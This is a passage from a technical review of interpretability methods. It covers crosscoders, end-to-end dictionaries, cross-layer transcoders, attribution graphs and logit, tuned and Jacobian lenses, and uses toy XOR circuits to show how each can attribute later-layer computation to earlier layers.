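It equals 1 if everything comes from one layer and 8 if all eight contribute equally. In *norm coherence*, $S_i^\ell$ is the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer $\ell$. In *functional coherence*, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when they set layer $\ell$ to zero at the crosscoder's input:

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f_i(h) - f_i(h \text{ with layer } \ell \text{ zeroed})|}{f_i(h) + \epsilon}\right],$$

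where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

For Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. The latents wrote to nearly all the layers, but their activations came mostly from one or two. The XOR latent has the same mismatch on a smaller scale. Its functional coherence is exactly 1, and its norm coherence is 1.57 out of 2 if its decoder at layer 2 has length 1.

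These figures come from one training run per model. Zeroing a layer also removes its average contribution, which is the same for every input, so a latent can seem to depend on a layer that carries no information about the text. Even so, the gap is large enough to discredit decoder weights as evidence of where a latent gets its information.

The separate values $S_i^\ell$ are more useful than the ratio for a claim about a particular layer. A latent with a functional coherence of 1 could read only layer 10 or only layer 17, and it would be safe to cite as a description of layer 10 only in the first case.

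Demou and colleagues regard the low coherence as a failure to find concepts that span layers. They propose tying each latent's weights at different layers together through shared factors, and hiding each layer from the encoder with 5% probability during training while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Together these changes roughly doubled functional coherence, and the number of latents that an AI judge classed as meaningful concepts rose by a factor of 3 to 13. In the modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0 despite a norm coherence of 5.8.

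This is progress if the aim is to find concepts, but it could make leakage worse. Training that hides layer 10 but still requires its reconstruction rewards latents for inferring layer 10 from the other layers, including later ones. A latent that depends on seven of eight layers is weak evidence of what any one of them contained.

### Editing a latent at one layer

To find out what a latent does, researchers often remove its contribution (ablation) or add more of it (steering) and see what changes. To ablate a latent in a single-layer dictionary, they simply run the network up to that layer, subtract the latent's activation times its decoder vector, and continue the run.

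To ablate a latent in an acausal crosscoder, researchers must first complete the run, because the latent's activation depends on later layers. They then subtract $f_i\, d_{\ell,i}$ at some layer $\ell$ and run the rest again. The size of an edit to layer 10 may therefore depend on layer 30's activations in the first run. The crosscoder also doesn't determine which layer to edit. Editing all of them at once is a problem too, because the residual stream carries each edit into later layers, where the edits accumulate.

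The XOR network shows how misleading the results can be. Take the input $a=1$, $b=0$, for which the latent is on, and ablate it at layer 1. Subtracting (0.4, 0.4) leaves (0.6, −0.4). The effect on layer 2 depends on how the network computes XOR, and there are at least two simple ways:

$$\text{(i)}\;\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{(ii)}\;\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

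The two formulas agree on every pair of bits. After the ablation, though, a network that uses formula (i) outputs 0.2 instead of 1, only because the ablation corrupted its two inputs. A researcher could mistake this drop for confirmation that layer 1 held the XOR feature and that the network used it. A network that uses formula (ii) still outputs 1, because the ablation shifted both bits equally and left their difference unchanged. Here a researcher would conclude that the latent doesn't matter, although its value is the network's output.

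Steering is no more reliable. Adding (0.4, 0.4) to the input (0, 0) raises the output of formula (i) from 0 to 0.8, as a researcher would hope. But adding it to (1, 1) lowers the output from 0 to −0.8. An edit at layer 2, where the network does represent XOR, would have had the expected effect in every case.

### Describing a whole run

Acausal crosscoders are still suitable for describing a complete run. Someone who wants to know whether a concept occurred anywhere in the network while it processed a token should use evidence from every layer, just as a radar engineer would use the whole recording to reconstruct a flight. But it would be a mistake to assign the concept to a particular layer on that basis.

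Lindsey and colleagues offer the best evidence for this use. They found that the crosscoder needed far fewer active latents than the 18 separate dictionaries to reconstruct all 18 layers together to a given accuracy. In principle, researchers could group matching latents from separate dictionaries afterwards, but randomness in training makes the latents hard to match.

A crosscoder can also follow a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer, because it identifies the concept by the inputs on which its latent is active. Most latents in the 18-layer model were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and their directions drifted even where they stayed strong. This gives a useful overview but doesn't show how a concept forms. As the team points out, a gradual rise could mean that several layers build a concept jointly, or that one layer produces it and the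 next amplifies it. The XOR latent suggests another possibility, that the concept isn't there yet and the decoder is reconstructing the features the concept will later be computed from.

Quality can also vary widely within one crosscoder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an acausal crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researchers replaced activations at one layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance this preserved. A score of 1 means all of it, and 0 means no better than setting the MLP activations there to zero. The score was above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The researchers also outlined how the crosscoder's single set of latents could, in principle, be used to prove a bound on the model's performance, but they did not expect a useful bound for the whole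 model because current crosscoders' errors are too large. Their crosscoder had only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, which is small, so larger ones may do better.

### Single-layer dictionaries that learn from later effects

A dictionary can read one layer only and still contain information about later ones. Ordinary sparse autoencoders aim to reconstruct activations, so they spend most of their capacity on directions that vary a lot, whether or not the network uses them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced this aim with a later one. They put the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the activation at layer $\ell$, ran the rest of the frozen network, and trained the dictionary to keep the network's output the same. Their fuller version has the loss

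$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) \;+\; \phi \sum_i f_i \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1} \|\hat h_k - h_k\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and the KL divergence measures how far the new output probabilities $\hat y$ are from the original $y$. The second term encourages sparsity, and the third penalises changes to the activations at later layers. The simpler version leaves out the third term. Neither version requires the dictionary to reconstruct layer $\ell$ itself.

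At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary autoencoder needed about 69 active latents per token. The simpler end-to-end version needed 28 and the fuller one 37, with a similar or smaller loss of performance. Shi and colleagues highlight another result from the same work, in which the ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction and the fuller version had two. Disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the output. This helps show what the network uses, but the activations do vary along that direction, and someone who treated the end-to-end dictionary as an inventory of the layer would largely miss that variation.

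In the XOR network, such a dictionary can also attribute too much to a layer. An end-to-end dictionary trained on layer 1, with layer 2 as the output, can keep the output exactly right using the latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, with decoders (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), neither latent is active, so the dictionary reconstructs (0, 0), which leads to the same output. This solution averages 0.375 active latents per input, compared with 0.5 for a pair of latents that represent $a$ and $b$, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Its latents represent "only $a$" and "only $b$". The dictionary's description of layer 1 therefore includes cancelling the two bits when both are 1, which the network does in layer 2.

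Braun and colleagues also worried that the reconstruction might reach the right output by a different route through the network. They found signs of this in the simpler version, which reproduced later layers' activations much less accurately than the ordinary autoencoder and learned quite different latents when retrained from a different random start. Adding the loss on later activations largely fixed both problems. That loss would not help in the XOR network, whose second layer keeps only the answer. But in a transformer, the residual stream usually carries something like $a$ and $b$ to later layers, and an error on (1, 1) would then show up in the added loss.

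Later work has reduced the compute this kind of training needs and extended the method. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes ordinary training for 95% of the data, followed by a short final phase that adds the output loss. Even this short phase adjusts the latents to what later layers do with them, so a dictionary trained mostly by reconstruction can still leak later computation into its explanations. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train a dictionary for every layer, starting at the top. The top layer's dictionary learns to preserve the output, and each one below it learns to predict the active latents of the one above.

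In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues traced a latent for positive evaluations from layer 14 to layer 17. They caution that their measures of correspondence between layers overlap with the dictionaries' training objective, and they rely more on interventions. Across eight language models, their dictionaries steered sentiment and truthfulness best in 15 of 16 comparisons, and both end-to-end dictionaries and crosscoders did better than ordinary autoencoders. These results are good evidence that learning from later effects makes dictionaries more useful for controlling a model, but they aren't evidence that layer 14 already represented everything the latent's name suggests.

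Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the ordinary reconstruction loss but use gradients to decide which latents may be active. An ordinary dictionary of this type keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores $z_i$. Theirs keeps the $k$ highest values of

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \big|\, d_i \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L}\, \big|,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector and $\nabla_h \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The second term estimates how much switching the latent off would change the loss. In GPT-2 small, adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of the words associated with it over five times as much, on average, as with an ordinary dictionary. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally easy to interpret.

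This dictionary has reading-time leakage, even though it looks like a single-layer dictionary. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through all the later layers, both during training and every time someone uses the dictionary. It also requires the actual next token, because the prediction loss depends on it. Suppose "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris" in one text and with "a" in another. The activation at "is" is identical in both, but the gradients differ, so the dictionary may describe the same activation with different latents.

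Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, use gradients only to rank the latents that an ordinary dictionary has already computed. They score each latent by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation. On reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, removing the ten highest-scoring latents at layer 9 cut exact-match accuracy from 100% to 51%, while removing the ten most active latents cut it only to 92%. The dictionary's account of layer 9 does not depend on later computation, and the answer affects only which latents the researchers select. This is selection leakage, which does no harm if they report the list as the latents that mattered for this answer. Presenting the same list as a summary of what layer 9 was representing is a problem, because it omits most of the active latents and the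 answer determined which ones remained.

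## Cross-layer transcoders and circuits that skip steps

A weakly causal crosscoder can compute a result before the network does, even though it never reads a later layer. The same weakness matters more in cross-layer transcoders, because researchers use them to work out which steps a model takes and in what order. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applied them this way to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and several other groups have since built their own versions.

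Let $h'_\ell$ be the residual stream just before the MLP block at layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the block's output. A cross-layer transcoder computes

$$f_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell h'_\ell), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, f_k,$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each latent reads one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the block at that layer and for every later block. Training minimises

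$$\sum_\ell \|\hat m_\ell - m_\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\big(c\, \|d_{\ell,i}\|\, f_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $d_{\ell,i}$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. An ordinary, per-layer transcoder has only the decoder for its own block.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads only one layer, so the transcoder has no reading-time leakage, but it can have fitting-time leakage. Training rewards a latent at layer 10 for predicting the outputs of every later block. If block 30 computes something that can be predicted at least roughly from layer 10's activations, training can make the layer 10 latent compute it instead.

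Letting latents write to much later layers avoids duplicating them. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so later blocks have to keep amplifying old information or new information drowns it out. Per-layer transcoders then learn a copy of the same latent at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues that this helps researchers distinguish new features from those the model carries forward.

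Cross-layer transcoders also work well as substitutes for MLP blocks. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of ten million latents, the modified model gave the same top next token as the original on half of their test prompts, a higher share than with per-layer transcoders.

### A two-step circuit in one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests whether the freedom to write ahead can hide a step. The researchers set a small network's weights by hand, so they knew its algorithm. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1, using two MLP layers and a residual stream but no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

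$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$

$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $n_1$ and $n_2$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has a single neuron,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so no two of them can interfere.

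The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input, all at layer 0. These latents wrote the final answer through their decoders for layer 1.

Only eight of the 32 latents at layer 0 were ever active, and they formed a lookup table. Four stood for the four inputs on which the answer is true, and set both the intermediate values and the final value. Each of the other four detected that the two values in one of the pairs were the same, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. When the answer was true, one latent was active. When it was false, two or three were active, and their contributions to the answer cancelled out.

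An explanation based on this transcoder would place the whole computation at layer 0, where the network computes only the two XORs. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their layer-1 latents read the four intermediate values and were active only when the answer was true, which matches the network.

Some readers objected that one layer is enough to solve this task, so perhaps a one-step account is acceptable. One layer is indeed enough:

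$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{a-b+c-d}{2}-1\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{a-b-c+d}{2}-1\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{b-a+c-d}{2}-1\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{b-a-c+d}{2}-1\big)$$

gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that no one-layer account can be faithful because the real circuit has two steps, and that the purpose of a transcoder is to teach people how the model solved the task. That seems right for any claim about order. Someone who only wants to predict the answer on these 16 inputs loses nothing by using the shortcut.

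Another reader suggested testing the transcoder on unusual inputs. The formula above shows how this could help. If every input shrinks to three-quarters of its size, say $a = c = 0.75$ and $b = d = -0.75$, the network's four neurons give 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so its output is 0, but the shortcut gives 0.5. Such a disagreement would expose the shortcut, but agreement wouldn't prove that the steps are the same. Lange points out that one model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and they would agree on every pair of numbers.

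### Why extra decoders cost so little

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. If a latent writes vectors of equal length to 16 layers, the concatenated vector is only four times as long as one of them, because its length grows with the square root of the number of layers. Sixteen separate latents, one per layer, would have 16 times the total length. The tanh widens this gap, since it caps each latent's penalty at $\lambda$ however much the latent writes. In transcoders that keep only the $k$ most active latents, extra decoders don't count towards the limit.

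So once a latent is active at an early layer, using it to predict a later block's output adds less sparsity penalty than activating a second latent at that block. A shallow shortcut may need many more latents in total than the real circuit does, but the penalty applies only to active latents.

The researchers suggest penalising the sum of the separate lengths, as the crosscoder loss in the previous section does. They had not yet trained a transcoder this way. Someone who tried it informally on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers, perhaps because the tanh still caps the penalty on each latent. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps and take much less compute to train, but it wouldn't help with the Boolean network, whose two steps are in neighbouring layers.

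### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers across layers. The imbalance therefore seems to come from the cross-layer transcoder's ability to write to later layers, not from GPT-2's activations.

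Researchers from five organisations found a different pattern in cross-layer transcoders they trained themselves. In their joint report, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, the number of active latents generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers. Concentration in the early layers is therefore not inevitable, and may depend on choices such as the activation function.

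The Boolean network write-up reports how much the latents at each layer contributed to the top prediction in Gemma 2 2B. (It gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.) The cumulative share rose roughly linearly with depth when per-layer transcoders were used, but nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1 with a cross-layer transcoder.

This result is ambiguous, because a cross-layer transcoder is designed to move repeated latents to the first layer where they occur. This is meant to handle *cross-layer superposition*, in which several successive blocks act like one wide block and build the same feature in parallel. Merging their work into one early latent is then accurate enough. It's a mistake only if a later block depends on what an earlier one computed. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by preventing the earlier layer's results from reaching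 the later layer and checking whether the behaviour survives. In the Boolean network, doing this makes the output 0 on every input, so layer 1 does depend on layer 0's results.

In a more specific case, Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short software licence, and predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of late latents that contribute to this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", while the other promotes present-tense verbs in general. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, the prediction comes largely from general knowledge of grammar, with a correction from memory.

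The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent of the present-tense group. Its latents for "sell" connected mainly to latents at layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are always active, which suggests the model simply looks up a memorised sequence.

The researchers then tested the present-tense latents directly and found them active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had similar effects on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses something the cross-layer transcoder missed, but weaker evidence that the transcoder missed it by taking a shortcut, since dictionaries miss features for many reasons. Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorised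 sequences, which may affect this example.

### Ordinary transcoders can be unfaithful too

Per-layer transcoders are not a safe standard of comparison either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he describes as very preliminary, trained one on a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

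On random, mostly zero inputs, the transcoder learned these two latents for each input. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of a single point $p$, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that was active specifically on $p$ and contributed

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The latents that normally handle the first three inputs changed so as to stay off when $p$ appeared. This saves active latents, because one does the work of three. But the original layer has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not. It happened only when the data contained repetition and the loss rewarded sparsity.

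This has the same cause as the Boolean shortcut, a loss that rewards producing the right output with few latents, but it isn't leakage from later computation because no later layer is involved. Per-layer transcoders have to match the network's output after every block using only that block's input, which limits how much their mechanism can differ from the network's. Cross-layer transcoders have to match the same outputs but can compute them many layers in advance.

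Something similar may happen in real models. The joint report cites evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. But when researchers analyze the same task with transcoders, they find latents that act as lookup tables for combinations of inputs.

As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. A Jacobian measures how much each output responds to a small change in each input. At $p$, each of the layer's outputs responds only to its own input, but the memorising latent makes each of the first three respond to all three inputs. The penalty removed that latent but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah doubts that a perfect match between the Jacobians is desirable in real models, where neurons contribute to many features.

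This kind of penalty could, in principle, also catch the Boolean shortcut. When the answer is true, the network's second layer responds to a change in any of the four intermediate values. The transcoder's prediction of that layer doesn't respond to them, because it comes entirely from latents that read the original inputs.

### Building an attribution graph

Researchers mostly use transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how the parts of a model produced one output. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors. An arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributed directly to the second.

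Ameisen and colleagues start with a completed run of the model on a prompt. They replace each MLP block with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an *error node*, which adds back the difference between the block's actual output and the reconstruction. They then hold two things constant at their values from the run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other, and the divisors that the network uses to normalise its activations. In the resulting *local replacement model*, every latent's activation before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

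For a source latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_{s,k}^{\top}\, J_{k \to t}\, e_t.$$

Here $d_{s,k}$ is the vector that $s$ writes to block $k$'s output, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J_{k \to t}$ is the fixed linear map between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. A single arrow therefore combines what the source latent writes at all the layers in between.

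The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it from the output backwards. They take the absolute size of each arrow, rescale the arrows into each node so that they add to one, and call the resulting matrix $\bar A$. The total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is then

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I.$$

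By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one arrow in 500.

### What the graph takes from the finished run

Freezing attention can hide the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further work found latents that mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. These latents probably direct attention to the right place. When researchers freeze attention, the graph's arrows already include that choice, so the model seems only to copy a letter.

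The size of an arrow from layer 5 to layer 20 depends on attention patterns that the model computes in the layers between. This is appropriate for measuring what the early latent contributed on this run, but it means the arrow's size can't show what the model had worked out by layer 5.

Error nodes bring in results that the transcoder could not compute. Each error node is the difference $m_\ell - \hat m_\ell$, so computing it requires the real block's output, and no arrows lead into it. If the transcoder misses an intermediate step, its result can enter the graph through an error node, and the graph won't show where that result came from. When Claude refused a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

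*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, an exploratory study of circuits built from sparse autoencoders, proposes that some errors contain the intermediate stages of a concept that a later dictionary recognises only once the concept is complete. Its authors call this proposal speculative and don't all agree with it. If it is correct, error nodes are a natural place to look for steps that a circuit appears to skip.

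Pruning introduces selection leakage because it keeps a latent in the graph only if that latent influenced the model's eventual output. It can remove latents at the same layer that represented alternatives the model did not end up using. The graph also leaves out inactive latents by default, even when their inactivity matters. For instance, familiar names suppress Claude's "can't answer" latents, but a graph of active latents does not show why those latents stayed off.

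Some of these problems disappear without transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, so no fitted dictionary can move a computation to an earlier layer. It still treats the model's nonlinear parts as constant multipliers taken from one run, and it leaves out how attention patterns form. Its graphs therefore describe that run, not how the model would respond if something changed.

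### Exact agreement with the model

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for. This sounds like strong support, but it follows from the arithmetic:

$$\hat m_\ell + (m_\ell - \hat m_\ell) = m_\ell,$$

whatever $\hat m_\ell$ is. A transcoder with random weights would agree with the model just as exactly. Ameisen and colleagues state plainly that the match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method with per-layer transcoders, notes that the match holds only on the given input because the error terms are specific to it.

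The replacement score is a more informative measure. It is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from error nodes, and a random transcoder would score poorly on it. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for their cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The joint report also found that cross-layer transcoders generally do better, even with the same number of parameters.

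But shorter paths also raise the score, even when they are shorter because they skip a real step. If error nodes supply 15% of the input to every node, a path with two steps keeps 72% of its influence and one with four steps keeps 52%. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path length was 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones, so some of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may come from having fewer steps.

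### Testing a circuit by intervention

Defenders of the method can reply that a graph is only a hypothesis until experiments on the original model confirm it, and Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs this way. Over 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough to make the graphs useful. They also applied the same disturbances to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the directions of the two responses were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer.

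Some of this agreement is automatic. To change a cross-layer latent, the researchers compute new outputs for a range of MLP blocks in advance and hold the blocks at those values. This stops the edits from accumulating, as they would in a crosscoder edited at every layer, but it also overwrites the real steps between the blocks. With attention frozen as well, a direct arrow from latent A to latent B is almost certain to pass the test, so the real test is whether the change in B then affects latent C as predicted.

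The Boolean network shows how a shortcut could pass an ablation test. The latent for the input $a = c = 1$, $b = d = -1$ writes $n_1$ and $n_3$ as well as the answer. Removing it therefore makes the answer disappear, as the graph predicts, even if the real second layer is free to respond. A better experiment removes something the graph treats as unnecessary. If we delete only $n_1$ between the two layers, the network's output falls from 1 to 0, whereas the shortcut predicts no change.

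Cross-layer transcoders do not always skip steps. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, used one with 2.5 million latents on Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained latents for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed these and strengthened the latents for California, the model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This took a large intervention, multiplying the Texas activations by −4 and the California ones by 10, but the specific change of answer is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state.

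The presence of an intermediate step in a graph, if the step passes a test like this, is stronger evidence about the model than a step's absence. In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contained a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents kept reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer graph did not show it. They left open whether the model itself has such a loop.

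## Lenses that translate early activations with the help of later layers

Cross-layer transcoders can attribute computation to too early a layer because researchers train them to predict the outputs of later blocks. Lenses have the same weakness in a simpler form. A model uses all its remaining layers to turn an intermediate activation into a word. A lens ranks words directly from that activation, so it must substitute something for those layers.

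### Three substitutes for the remaining layers

The *logit lens* leaves the remaining layers out. It applies the model's last two steps, a normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ that scores every vocabulary token, directly to the activation at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if no later layer added anything, so it takes only the final readout from later in the network. But early layers may represent a concept in a different direction from the one $W_U$ reads, which makes the lens's output meaningless or trivial. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that in two of the models it tested, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

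Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix and a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Belrose and colleagues choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. They argue that, unlike training a probe on correct answers, this does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. That is true of the model as a whole but not of layer $\ell$, because training still rewards that layer's lens for predicting an answer that the model finds only in later layers.

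The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and replaces the remaining layers with their average effect. On a single prompt, the Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer at position $t'$. The J-lens averages this over many prompts, over positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

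$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

A word ranks highly if the activation, across many contexts, tends to make the model output that word now or later. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix this general tendency with how the model uses the activation in that prompt.

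Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write out what the logit lens omits. Within one position, the Jacobian is a product over the later layers:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(I + J^k_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\big(I + J^k_{\mathrm{Attn}}\big).$$

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each route from layer $\ell$ to the output. The logit lens keeps only $I$, the route straight up the residual stream, while the J-lens also includes the routes through all the later blocks. Some of those blocks only re-express a concept in the directions that $W_U$ decodes, which is the translation a lens should supply. Others compute new concepts from old ones, and the product combines both effects without separating them.

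All three lenses take only the activation at the cut as input, so later computation can leak into their explanations only when researchers fit the tuned lens or average the Jacobians.

### Anthropic's comparison

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover two-step facts, questions in other languages, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. They counted a concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ words at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into a score that equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

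The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and evoked concepts and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the evocative passages, where the researchers read the activation just before a line break or a full stop. A lens that predicts the next token produces little except punctuation at those positions.

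They also tested whether the model uses the directions each lens associates with a concept. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one concept for another, as in the spider and ant example, also worked best with J-lens directions. On 50 two-step prompts, these swaps changed the answer to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

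The order reversed when they measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ is close to the identity, and its advantage comes from its constant $b_\ell$, which probably encodes little more than which tokens are common.

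These results are strong evidence that the J-lens finds concepts the model uses, but weaker evidence about when the model computes them. A concept counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, so a lens that showed every concept ten layers too early would get the same score. The intervention results also favour the J-lens partly because its directions are defined as the ones with the largest average effect on the output. The best evidence on timing is the arithmetic example, where patching confirmed the depths the J-lens gave.

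### Why the best predictor gives a worse account

A lens that printed the model's final answer at every layer would predict the output perfectly but reveal nothing about any layer. The tuned lens takes only one activation as input, so it can't do this completely, but its training pushes it towards doing so. In the example whose answer is "red", "Mars" is not the next word, so training penalises the tuned lens for ranking "Mars" highly, even at a layer where the model is representing Mars.

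Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens's objective as correlational and their own as causal. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, develops this point in his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a collection that Anthropic invited and published. If a model represents basketball at layer 10, regression finds whatever tends to be in the last layer in such cases, including associations that later layers added. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase in "basketball", which Nanda thinks is too small to set off much further processing.

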